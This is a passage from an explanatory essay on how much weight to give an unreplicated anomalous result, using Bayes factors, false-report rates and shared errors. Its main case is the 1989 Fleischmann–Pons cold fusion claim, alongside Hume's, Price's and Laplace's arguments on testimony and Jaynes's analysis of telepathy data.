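# How much weight to give an unreplicated anomalous result: Bayesian and base-rate reasoning, with cold fusion as the test case

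## What an unreplicated anomaly is, and how Bayes' rule weighs one

On 23 March 1989 the University of Utah announced that two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of Utah, had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons passed a current between a platinum anode and a palladium cathode in a small cell of heavy water, which contains deuterium (a heavier form of hydrogen) in place of ordinary hydrogen. The current split the water and drove deuterium into the palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. In *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (1989), they reported more than 10 watts of excess heat, meaning heat beyond what the electrical input and known chemistry can supply, from each cubic centimetre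 of palladium for over 120 hours. Scientists elsewhere began trying to repeat the work within hours. By November most of the laboratories that had tried reported negative results, according to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a review for the US Department of Energy.

Journalists and scientists called the claim cold fusion. Researchers who still work on it often prefer the name "low-energy nuclear reactions", or LENR. The dispute is a good test case for a more general problem, in which a competent laboratory reports something that established theory rules out, others try to reproduce it and mostly fail, and a reader who cannot inspect the apparatus has to decide how much to believe the original report.

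An anomaly is an experimental result that conflicts with well-supported theory or with earlier measurements. Fleischmann and Pons claimed that their cells gave off unexplained heat and that a nuclear process made it. *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, a June 1989 news report in Physics Today, pointed out that heat alone does not prove fusion. Known fusion reactions also release particles such as neutrons, and the Utah cells seemed to give off about a billion times too few. Fleischmann and Pons concluded that a "hitherto unknown nuclear process" supplied most of the energy. Someone could reasonably accept the heat and doubt the fusion, so each claim needs its own probability.

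### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, fixes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The prior probability is how likely a claim is before one takes the new result into account, and the posterior probability is how likely it is afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% probability is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. In that form the rule is a single multiplication:

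*posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor*

The Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls it the "likelihood ratio". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, the probability of H given E is P(H) × P(E if H) ÷ P(E), and the probability that H is false given E is P(not H) × P(E if not H) ÷ P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the multiplication above. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

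A medical test illustrates Bayes' rule. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it and 3% of the people who don't. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 2,997 also test positive. So only 90 of the 3,087 people who test positive, or about 2.9%, have the disease. In odds, the prior is 1 to 999 and the Bayes factor is 90% ÷ 3% = 30, so the posterior odds are 30 to 999, which is again a probability of about 2.9%.

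The 3% in this example is the chance that a healthy person tests positive. People often misread it as the chance that a person who tests positive is healthy, which is about 97%. The two numbers differ so much because healthy people are so much more common than sick ones. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an example with a much worse test, which flags 30% of healthy patients, but a much more common disease, with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. The Bayes factor there is only 3, but the posterior odds of disease are 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. A positive result from a poor test can therefore leave a higher probability of disease than one from a good test, if the poor test is for a much more common disease.

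The same reasoning applies to a laboratory. The hit rate, r, is the probability that an attempt reports the effect if the effect exists. The false-report rate, e, is the probability that an attempt reports the effect if it does not exist, whether through chance, faulty apparatus, misanalysis or fraud. When a laboratory reports the effect, the Bayes factor is r ÷ e. Since r cannot exceed 1, the Bayes factor from any one laboratory's result cannot exceed 1 ÷ e.

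Statistical significance covers only part of e. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if chance alone were at work. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calculates that a p-value of 0.01 raises a prior of 50% to nearly 94%, but a prior of 1% to only about 13%. Even these figures are generous, because the calculation favours the hypothesis as much as possible by assuming that the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one. They also account only for chance, but a badly placed thermometer can also produce a very small p-value.

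### Where the numbers come from

Researchers get the three numbers for the medical test by counting how many people have the disease and checking the test on thousands of patients. No one had comparable data for fusion in palladium, so a reader in 1989 had to find the numbers elsewhere.

One way to estimate the prior and the false-report rate is to use base rates: how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, and how often experiments of a given kind have gone wrong. A base rate depends on the reference class, the group of past cases one counts, and the choice can matter a great deal. One could put the Utah report in the class of claims about fusion in palladium, which had a poor record. In 1926 Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters in Berlin reported that hydrogen had turned into helium in palladium, then withdrew the claim because the helium had come from the air. The Swedish scientist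 John Tandberg made a similar claim for an electrolytic cell in 1927 and failed to get a patent on it. One could also put the report in the class of heat measurements by leading electrochemists, such as Fleischmann, a fellow of the Royal Society with more than 240 papers. Errors in that class are presumably much rarer. Neither class is wrong, and a careful reader would probably use the palladium record mainly for the prior and the record of skilled electrochemists mainly for the false-report rate.

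Pons said in the announcement that the experiment had "a one in a billion chance of working", though he added that it made perfectly good sense. This was a remark rather than a calculation, but taken literally as a prior, it would mean that the evidence needed a Bayes factor of a billion just to bring the claim to even odds.

In Bayesian terms, the two sides in 1989 were arguing about different quantities. Fleischmann and Pons wrote that it was "inconceivable" that so much heat could come from anything but a nuclear process, which amounts to saying that e was close to zero. But their argument rules out only chemical explanations, and it assumes the cells really gave off the heat. An error in the calorimetry, the measurement of heat, would produce the same report with no heat to explain. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, argued from the prior instead. He wrote in an April editorial that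 the Utah result could be an artefact, a product of the apparatus or the method, and "given its improbability, is most likely to be one". *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the editorial; some of these three work in the field, and they call their history partial in both senses of the word. Maddox's inference is sound if the prior is low enough compared with the false-report rate, but the quoted sentence gives no figure for either.

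Two readers can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and reach very different conclusions because their priors differ. Suppose they agree that a report deserves a Bayes factor of 30. If one began by giving the claim a chance of 1 in 100, that reader ends at about 23%. If the other began at one in a million, that reader ends at about 1 in 33,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when scientists design an experiment so that everyone can agree on how probable each result is under each hypothesis, any remaining dispute comes down to priors. Cold fusion was a harder case because people also disagreed about how often careful calorimetry goes wrong and how often a real effect would show up.

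### Three ways of repeating a result

A second positive result should raise the odds further, and Bayes' rule accounts for it by multiplying again. In the medical example, a second positive test raises the odds from 30:999 to 900:999, a probability of about 47%. This holds only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If a harmless substance in the patient's blood caused the first false alarm, another run on the same sample will very likely give another, and the second result adds almost no evidence. The value of a repeat depends on which errors it could reveal, and "repeating" a result can mean quite different things.

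Researchers can check a result by reanalysing the data without repeating the experiment. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) uses "reproducibility" for running the same analysis on the same data and "robustness" for trying other justifiable analyses on them, though fields differ in how they use these words. Such checks can catch errors and doubtful assumptions. The errata to the Utah paper cut the highest figure for excess heat in one table from 1,224% to 308% of break-even, the point where heat output equals input. They also shrank the vertical scale of a gamma-ray spectrum by a factor of 25. Nathan Lewis, a chemist at Caltech, questioned an assumption behind the most favourable column of that table, a cell voltage of 0.5 volts, which he thought was about six times too low. Finding these problems did not require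 a new cell, but an analysis without errors does not show that the temperature readings were accurate.

The original team can also run the experiment again in its own laboratory. Fleischmann and Pons had worked on their procedure for five and a half years before the announcement, and their paper covers electrodes of several sizes at several currents. Such repeats average out random scatter but not systematic error, which pushes the readings the same way each time. A group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons in 1989, then withdrew the claim after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. More runs with the same detector in the same warm conditions would have produced more false readings.

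The strongest check is for other people to repeat the experiment elsewhere with their own equipment, since they are least likely to share the original mistakes. They can still share an assumption that, if wrong, can mislead several laboratories at once. In 1989, for example, many groups used open cells and calculated the heat by assuming that the deuterium and oxygen gases escaped without recombining.

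A negative result from a second laboratory can also be hard to interpret, because that laboratory may not have done the same experiment. Messinger and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine replication: access to a complete protocol, a match in the key materials and methods, and no departures except deliberate ones. They argue that the great majority of the 1989 attempts fell short of this standard, because the Utah paper omitted or blurred the preparation of the palladium, the cell geometry and the calibration. They have a point about the paper, but nobody can match everything, and a claimant can always find some difference to blame. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) notes that no replication is strictly exact, and that calling a new study a replication commits one to a theory about which conditions matter. "Replication" here means a repeat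 that matches the conditions thought to matter, and an attempt that only approximates them is an approximate replication. An unreplicated result may therefore be one that nobody has tried to replicate, one that others have tried and failed to get, or one that others have tested only roughly. These situations call for different amounts of doubt, and the National Academies warn that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean that something was wrong with the original.

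### Kinds of evidence

The Energy Research Advisory Board gave three reasons for scepticism about cold fusion: many laboratories had found no excess heat, the expected fusion products were missing, and established theory said that the process should not happen. These reasons affect different parts of the calculation. Theory bears mainly on the prior. It can make a claim very improbable, but it does not identify the fault in a particular calorimeter, and a reader who relies on it should allow for some chance that it does not cover the case. The record of past errors, in physics and other fields, bears on the false-report rate. Repeats test the claim directly, and the weight of a failed repeat depends on the hit rate. If a real effect would appear in only one cell in ten, a single blank cell means little. The board acknowledged this difficulty in its preamble. It said that the strongest proponents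 agreed that the experiments were not consistent, so they could attribute any failure to unknown causes.

The missing fusion products are a different kind of test, because a neutron counter and a calorimeter go wrong in different ways. By the known reactions, one watt of fusion heat should come with about a trillion nuclei of tritium or helium every second, which are far easier to detect than the heat. A believer can answer that an unknown process makes heat without the usual products. The board replied that this requires a second surprise, because the nuclei must fuse at room temperature and also yield different products from every known case.

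Expert judgement is the remaining kind of evidence, and it is partly based on the other kinds. A panel can look at unpublished data, visit laboratories and notice problems that an outsider would miss. But its verdict also reflects the failed repeats and the theory that the outsider already knows about. Someone who has already lowered the probability of cold fusion because most laboratories found no heat should not count the verdict of an unconvinced panel that read those laboratories' reports as fully independent evidence.

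## Why the chance of error limits what one laboratory's result can prove

Since a p-value accounts only for chance, it helps to split the false-report rate, e, into two parts. Let a be the probability that chance alone produces the report when the effect does not exist, and let m be the probability that undetected error or fraud does. Both are small, so e is very nearly a + m, and the Bayes factor becomes

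*Bayes factor = r ÷ (a + m)*

More data can push a as close to zero as the laboratory likes, but it does not change m, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1 ÷ m. If the chance of an undetected mistake is one in fifty, a report cannot multiply the odds that the effect is real by more than fifty, even if its p-value is one in a trillion.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a claimed effect a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and that a laboratory looking for it would report it 80% of the time if it existed. The laboratory then reports the effect at "five sigma", or five standard deviations from the average result expected from chance, which is the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics. Chance alone gives a result at least that far out, in the expected direction, about 2.9 times in 10 million.

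If chance were the only possible source of error, the Bayes factor would be 0.8 ÷ 0.00000029, or about 2.8 million. Multiplying it by prior odds of 1 to 9,999 gives posterior odds of about 276 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

If there is also a 2% chance that the laboratory has made an unnoticed mistake that looks like the effect, the Bayes factor falls to 0.8 ÷ 0.0200003, or about 40. The posterior odds are then 40 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of m, the chance of such a mistake, with the prior, the hit rate and the five-sigma result unchanged. All the figures are illustrative.

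| Chance of undetected error or fraud (m) | Bayes factor | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.8 million | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 78,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 12,500 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 7% |
| 1 in 50 | 40 | 0.4% |

In the bottom row, greater statistical significance barely raises the Bayes factor. A three-sigma result, which chance produces about 1.35 times in 1,000, would have a Bayes factor of 37. Chance produces a five-sigma result more than 4,000 times less often, but its Bayes factor is only 40.

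To bring this claim to an even chance, the chance of error, e, has to be about 1 in 12,500. If 12,500 equally careful laboratories had looked for an effect that did not exist, only about one would have reported it. That is hard to believe of a difficult experiment. Still, the report with a 2% chance of error raised the probability from 0.01% to 0.4%, so ignoring it completely would also be a mistake, though a smaller one than looking only at the five sigma.

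Ted Bunn, a physicist at the University of Richmond, applied the same reasoning to "hydrinos", a supposed lower-energy state of hydrogen promoted by Randell Mills and his company BlackLight Power. In *Thomas Bayes says that I shouldn't believe in hydrinos*, Bunn gave quantum physics a one-in-a-million chance of being badly wrong, a figure he considered much too high, and Mills only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having made a mistake or misread the results. Quantum physics still came out about 99% likely. One commenter objected that Mills was clever, showed no sign of fraud and had staked his career on results due within a year. Bunn answered that all of this was consistent with Mills being sincere but mistaken. The commenter's points justify lowering the part of m that comes from fraud, but they leave the part that comes from honest error roughly unchanged.

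### Hume, Price and Laplace

People were comparing the improbability of an event with the improbability of a false report well before anyone applied this reasoning to laboratories. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature. He argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* that testimony could establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event. If a man says he saw a dead person come back to life, Hume weighs the chance that the man is lying or mistaken against the chance that it happened, and says he would "always reject the greater miracle".

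A report makes a claim more likely than not when r × prior odds is greater than e. For a very improbable claim, a false report has to be even less probable than the claim. The philosopher of science John Earman derives an equivalent condition in *Hume's Abject Failure* and concludes that Hume's maxim is true but nearly empty, because it amounts to saying that testimony makes a miracle credible if it makes the miracle more probable than not. Whether testimony does this depends on the actual probabilities, and Earman thinks Hume never showed that it never does.

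Hume added that even when testimony outweighs the contrary evidence, one should believe the event only to the extent that remains after "deducting" that evidence. Earman objects that this counts the contrary evidence twice. The same mistake is easy to make with anomalies. Someone who has given a claim low prior odds and multiplied them by the Bayes factor should not lower the result again because the claim is incredible.

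Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had arranged the posthumous publication of Bayes's essay, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). He thought that Hume's rule would lead people to reject most of what they rightly believe. Before a lottery takes place, the odds against any particular result are much greater than the odds against a reporting error, yet everyone accepts the result on ordinary testimony. He also imagined a newspaper that is right two times out of three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. Rejecting all nine because newspaper errors are more common than such events would mean claiming that a paper that is right six times in nine is never right. Price concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth".

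This is a serious objection, because it seems to show that the prior hardly matters. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed two problems in *On the Probability of Testimonies* that show when Price is right, and he worked through them with numbers in an 1814 essay. An urn contains the numbers 1 to 1,000. Someone draws one, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that it was 79. If it was 79, the witness would say so nine times in ten. If it was some other number, the witness would have to make an error, which happens one time in ten, and then name 79 out of the 999 wrong numbers. A false report of 79 therefore has a probability of only 1 in 9,990. The Bayes factor is 0.9 × 9,990, or 8,991, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into odds of 9 to 1. The reported number is therefore 90% likely to be right, as Price said.

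Now suppose that the urn contains 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness reports a white ball. The prior is still 1 in 1,000 and the witness is still wrong one time in ten. But the only way to be wrong about a black ball is now to call it white, so the probability of a report of white when the ball is black is 1 in 10. The Bayes factor is 9 and the posterior probability is 9 in 1,008, which is less than 1%. Price had treated this kind of case like the lottery. He thought that if a witness who was wrong one time in ten reported a black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, the odds would be nine to one that the report was true. The correct probability is 1 in 12.

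The e in Bayes' rule is therefore the probability of this particular false report, which can be far smaller than the probability of making some error. A report of excess heat is more like the white ball, because a faulty calorimeter reads either too high or too low, and so a large share of the possible faults would produce the anomaly. A spectral line at an energy theorists had predicted is more like the lottery number, because a stray signal could have appeared anywhere in the spectrum.

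The newspaper example holds for another reason. If two-thirds of a newspaper's reports of uncommon events are true, that figure is already the posterior probability that such a report is true, and it accounts for the rarity of the events. Someone who knew that two-thirds of anomalous results from a certain kind of laboratory had held up could likewise use that figure without the calculation. The closest equivalent in physics is its record of surprising measurements that later turned out right or wrong.

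Laplace also showed that if the witness in the lottery case has bet on 79, so that one in nine of the witness's false reports would name it, the probability that 79 really came up drops from 90% to 7.5%. Price had noticed the same problem. He described friends who bet that a certain number will come up first in a lottery. If someone who knows about the bet tells them that it did, they hesitate to believe it, even if this person has no money at stake. They would, however, believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. A physicist who knows where a spectral line ought to be, and can keep adjusting the analysis until one appears there, is in much the same position as the person who knows about the bet.

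Earman concludes from Laplace's urns that for any witness who sometimes errs or lies, there is some story too improbable for that witness to make credible. But unless a story has a prior probability of exactly zero, some possible witness would be reliable enough to make it credible. The limit on what a particular laboratory's result can prove therefore depends on its chance of error. A better experiment can raise that limit, and so can a second laboratory whose errors are independent of the first's. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) recounts Price's argument that several independent witnesses, each fallible, could together overcome a very great improbability.

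### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

Laplace wrote that more extraordinary events need stronger proofs. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the modern version, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", in *Broca's Brain* (1979). A contributor to the American Dialect Society's mailing list traced Sagan's wording to the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi said he had coined the phrase, and in *On the Extraordinary* (1978) he used the form "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof."

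Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" and that people use the maxim to dismiss work that is merely unfamiliar. He would reserve the word for claims that a huge body of evidence directly contradicts. That seems a good rule, and such claims would have a very low prior. Truzzi similarly argued that most people find the Loch Ness Monster stranger than telepathy, even though an undiscovered large animal would change zoology much less than telepathy would change psychology. How strange a claim feels is therefore a poor guide to its prior.

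Deming is less convincing on the other half of the maxim, where he holds that extraordinary evidence is just an extraordinarily large number of observations. More observations from the same apparatus reduce a but not m.

### When strong data make error more likely

The most extreme illustration comes from telepathy research. In 1954 S. G. Soal and F. Bateman published the results of card-guessing experiments with Gloria Stewart, who had a one in five chance of guessing each card. Over 37,100 trials, chance would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly made 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

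In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes first compared two hypotheses, pure chance and a telepathic ability that let Stewart guess right about 25% of the time. The data favour telepathy by a factor of roughly 10¹³⁶. That would overwhelm practically any prior, including Jaynes's own of about one in ten billion. Yet he did not believe Stewart was telepathic, and he thought his disbelief was rational.

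Jaynes argued that the comparison left out everything else that could have produced the published figures. The researchers might have kept careless records or omitted Stewart's bad days. Stewart might have tricked them with a small mirror, or someone might have invented the data. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the innocent ones, and his argument was the same whether the researchers or their readers were deceived.

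Suppose a reader gives deception in this broad sense a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and that deception would be about as likely as telepathy to produce such scores. The data all but eliminate chance, but the odds of deception over telepathy stay at ten million to one. Telepathy rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million, a factor of 1,000, which is exactly the 1 ÷ m limit. Deception rises from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. If the data had favoured either over chance by only 100 to 1, chance would still have been the best explanation, at about 91%. The stronger data therefore shift the reader's belief from chance to deception and leave telepathy very improbable. Jaynes mentions that later work on Soal's experiments found further evidence of deception.

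The assumption that error explains the data as easily as the claim does won't always be true. Stewart's score was only about five percentage points above chance, and it reached 25.8 standard deviations because there were so many trials. A small, steady bias could have produced it. Large effects are harder to explain by error, because large faults are rarer than small ones. An unexplained 1% of extra heat could come from any of dozens of minor faults, but error could explain a cell that gave off three times its input power only if the fault were very large. The size of an effect can therefore lower m, while the number of standard deviations alone cannot. How much it does so depends on whether one ordinary mistake, such as a wrong calibration constant, could greatly change the calculated heat.

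### How calibration, blinding and controls help

If m is the problem, good experimental practice should reduce it, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much. Franklin and Howson (1988), in *It Probably Is a Valid Experimental Result*, gave a Bayesian account of why experimenters' checks are good reasons to trust a result. An instrument that works properly will almost certainly give the right answer when it measures something already known, but a faulty one may not. A right answer therefore makes it more probable that the instrument works, and the increase is greater if a faulty instrument would have been likely to fail.

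In the worked example, suppose that the 2% chance of error is all due to the calorimeter. The experimenters put an electric heater of known power in the cell and check that the calorimeter measures that power correctly. Suppose also that this check would expose nine in ten of the faults that could imitate the effect, and that a sound calorimeter always passes. If the calorimeter passes, the chance of a remaining fault falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The Bayes factor rises from 40 to about 390, and the posterior probability from 0.4% to nearly 4%. An afternoon's calibration therefore raises the posterior far more than the move from three sigma to five did. For the posterior to reach 50%, all the checks together could miss only about one fault in 250.

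Repeating the same calibration would add very little, since it would probably miss the same faults again. A useful check must be able to catch faults that earlier checks could not, under the conditions of the real experiment. The Georgia Tech group's neutron detector gave false readings when its temperature changed, so a calibration at a steady temperature would not have exposed the problem.

Controls can reveal faults that do not depend on the claimed effect. If experimenters run a second cell that is identical except that it should not produce the effect, any "excess heat" there suggests a fault in the method. A control that shows no excess heat is weaker evidence if the two cells differ in other ways, because a fault could depend on one of those differences.

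Blinding puts experimenters in the position of Price's stranger, who had never heard of the bet. If the people who read the thermometers and analyse the data do not know which cell is which, their hopes cannot bias the errors towards the interesting answer. A random mistake is then as likely to make the control cell look hot as the real one. But blinding does not correct for an instrument that reads high only in the real cell. None of these methods protects much against determined fraud by the people running them, which is one reason outside access to the apparatus and raw data is valuable.

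### Is the chance of error just a guess?

A believer could fairly complain that m lets a sceptic dismiss any result, however careful the laboratory, by saying that an unnoticed mistake is still more likely than the claim. Truzzi wrote that parapsychologists often pointed out that their controls were stricter than those in most of experimental psychology, and their critics replied that of course they should be. Some parapsychologists concluded that nothing would ever convince these critics. Earman would count that as a failure on the sceptic's side, because he thinks any adequate account of evidence has to leave open the possibility of establishing even a resurrection, though it should also give little credibility to most actual reports.

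The complaint is justified against a sceptic who sees the result and then picks an m large enough to dismiss it. But m is an estimate of how often experiments of a certain kind fail, and it can be wrong. A sceptic who gives a laboratory a 2% chance of error when it reports something astonishing should use about the same figure for its ordinary work, unless the astonishing experiment is harder. Ordinary reports remain credible at that figure. With the same hit rate of 80%, an effect with a prior of 1 in 10 would have an 82% probability of being real after the laboratory reported it. A sceptic who needs an m of 50% to dismiss a result, however, implies that the laboratory's reports are hardly evidence of anything.

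A starting value for m should come from the record of comparable experiments, ideally one that neither side chose for this dispute. People will disagree about what is comparable. Earman notes that religious enthusiasts in general may often be wrong about miracles, while witnesses determined to keep false miracles out of their religion may rarely be. Similarly, a laboratory that has spent months trying to explain away its own result belongs in a class with a lower error rate than one that hurried to announce it. The value should then change as the results of checks come in. A sceptic who still puts m at 2% after the laboratory has passed a calibration that would have caught most faults is ignoring evidence, and so is a claimant who rules out error when nobody has checked.

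Critics also need different evidence for general and specific claims. A critic who says that about one such experiment in fifty goes wrong needs a record of past experiments, while one who says the thermometer was in the wrong place needs evidence about that thermometer. Truzzi argued in 1987 that a critic who attributes a result to an artefact has made a claim and has a burden of proof like anyone else, whereas someone who says only that the original claim remains unproved does not. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), who analyse the burden of proof in Bayesian terms, warn that people often use it as a rhetorical move without understanding the principles behind it.

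The philosopher Deborah Mayo raises a more basic objection in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*. When an experiment disagrees with a theory, logic alone does not show whether the theory or some assumption about the experiment is wrong. Mayo argues that Bayesian reconstructions do not solve this problem, and that scientists solve it in practice by testing the assumptions separately. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she asks for tools that help researchers get reliable data. She has a point, since Bayes' rule cannot find a faulty thermometer. But the two approaches fit together well enough here, because a Bayesian needs separate tests of the thermometer, the calibration and the analysis to put a defensible number on m.

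Fraud is the hardest part of m to estimate. Truzzi thought that presuming fraud without any evidence had no place in science, because nothing could refute the presumption. Beauregard (1978), in *Comments on Marcello Truzzi's Paper*, disagreed and defended sceptics who suspect fraud without direct evidence as applying a reasonable burden of proof. Both can be right if one separates an accusation from a base rate. Saying that Soal cheated requires evidence about Soal, but a reader who cannot inspect the records should still allow for the small fraction of published results that are fraudulent.

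Others had applied this reasoning to Jaynes's own work. He and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a way of estimating frequencies in signals, such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but they found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by giving away the programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose.

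Something similar happened with meteorites. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, for what seemed good physical reasons. In 1803 a fall at L'Aigle in Normandy left fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other French scientists could study for themselves, and educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds.

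## What failed and successful repeats show

The stones at L'Aigle lay in the fields for anyone to pick up. With most laboratory anomalies, each group has to produce the effect for itself, and when many groups try, a few usually report it and the rest don't. Bayes' rule deals with such a mixed record one attempt at a time. A positive result multiplies the odds by r ÷ e, as before. A negative result multiplies them by (1 − r) ÷ (1 − e), since an attempt misses a real effect with probability 1 − r and correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − e. If k out of n independent attempts report the effect, the Bayes factor for the whole record is

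*(r ÷ e)ᵏ × ((1 − r) ÷ (1 − e))ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

### Ten successes in a hundred

Suppose 100 laboratories independently look for an effect, 10 report it, and the hit rate, r, is 0.15. A rate this low is plausible. Messinger and colleagues cite Peter Hagelstein, a cold fusion researcher at MIT, who reports that Fleischmann and Pons said they found excess heat in only 10–20% of their cathodes.

If the false-report rate, e, is 0.02, each positive multiplies the odds by 7.5 and each negative by about 0.87. The ten positives raise the odds by a factor of about 560 million and the ninety negatives lower them by a factor of about 365,000, so the whole record favours the effect by about 1,500 to 1. If e is 0.10, each positive multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and each negative by about 0.94, so the same record counts about 3 to 1 against the effect.

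The expected number of reports explains the difference. If the effect is real, about 15 of the 100 laboratories should report it. If it isn't, an e of 0.02 should produce about two false reports, so ten would be hard to explain as errors. With an e of 0.10, ten is the expected number of false reports. Ten reports favor neither hypothesis when e is about 0.06, which is a plausible error rate for a difficult measurement.

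Sceptics who cite the ninety failures and believers who cite the ten successes therefore can't settle the question without knowing the false-report rate, e. Defenders of cold fusion have argued that the failures don't matter, because if a hundred people fish in a lake and five come back with a fish, there are fish in the lake. This is correct for fishing, where e is practically zero because hardly anyone brings a fish back from an empty lake by mistake. Whether it is correct for calorimetry depends on how often calorimeters show heat that isn't there.

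Laboratories can measure e, the rate of false reports, by running controls, or blanks. To show with 95% confidence that e is below 2%, a laboratory would need about 150 blanks without a false report. Few experimenters studying a new effect have done anything of the kind. *Technical Status of Cold Fusion Results* (Worledge, 1990) reports that one group at Los Alamos had found tritium, a possible fusion product, in at least nine of 41 cells, but had run no control cells with ordinary water. In slides for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), Sandia National Laboratories reported no heat, tritium or neutrons from its Utah-type cells in runs of up to 45 days, but also listed "unexpected" false neutron signals. Such false signals give a laboratory some information about e that its successes alone do not.

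### Errors that several laboratories share

The formula multiplies the attempts' Bayes factors because it assumes that the attempts' errors are independent. If three laboratories report an effect, with r = 0.8 and e = 0.02, each report has a Bayes factor of 40. If the reports are independent, their combined Bayes factor is 40 × 40 × 40, or 64,000.

Now suppose that, if the effect does not exist, there is a 1% chance that a single flaw produces all three reports. The experimenters may have bought the same faulty instrument, for example, or used the same wrong formula for the heat that escapes. If the effect is real, all three will report it with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If it isn't, the probability of three false reports is about 1%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw, because the probability of three separate errors is only eight in a million. The Bayes factor is therefore about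 51, less than 0.1% of what it would be if the errors were independent.

More repeats of the same sort would not help. With the same 1% chance of a common flaw, six successes out of six have a Bayes factor of only about 26, compared with 51 for three out of three. An effect that appears 80% of the time will appear in all six attempts only about 26% of the time, while the flaw would produce six successes every time. If instead three of the laboratories used one kind of calorimeter and three used another, and the flaws of the two kinds were independent, the factors of 51 would multiply to about 2,600. This is why a repeat with a new method is so much more informative than another with the old one. The Energy Research Advisory Board recommended that cold fusion researchers use alternative kinds of calorimetry and that groups exchange materials. Exchanging materials distinguishes an effect of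 the metal from an effect of the laboratory, which ordinary repeats do not. If a piece of palladium that gave heat in one laboratory gives none in any other, the cause probably lies in the first laboratory rather than in the metal.

A longer run of agreement can be weaker evidence than a shorter one. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out several cases, the main one being witnesses who view a police line-up. Based on experiments with mock crimes, Gunn and colleagues assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, so that every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous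 witnesses and then falls. After thirteen it is about 52%, barely above the starting point, because thirteen witnesses with such poor memories would almost never agree unless the line-up was biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses in agreement are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had found guilty. They caution that real judges talk to each other, so the exact figures mean little. Their result also depends on the biased line-up giving no information about guilt. If a flawed test still distinguishes slightly between the two possibilities, enough repeats will push the probability up again, though it may take a great many.

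Someone who claims that an effect is delicate and appears in only a small fraction of attempts should be uneasy if one laboratory gets it every time. The laboratory may have found the right procedure, or its instrument may always read high.

### Effects that appear only under unknown conditions

Most claimants have the opposite problem. When others fail to repeat their result, they say the effect needs conditions that nobody yet knows how to produce reliably. Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist who had just won a Nobel Prize, co-chaired the Energy Research Advisory Board's cold fusion panel in 1989 and took this argument seriously enough to threaten to resign over it. According to Messinger and colleagues, he offered at the panel's last meeting to withdraw his resignation if the report opened with a preamble he had drafted. The panel agreed, with small changes. The preamble acknowledges that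 proponents could attribute any failure to unknown causes, and says that "even a single short but valid cold fusion period would be revolutionary". It concludes that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims were proved or disproved.

Ramsey was right that failures cannot strictly refute such a claim. But if an effect often fails to appear for unknown reasons, r is low, and a low r also makes each success weaker evidence for the effect. The table gives the Bayes factors for several hit rates, with e fixed at 0.02, and the last column applies them to the record of 10 positives in 100 independent attempts. All the figures are illustrative.

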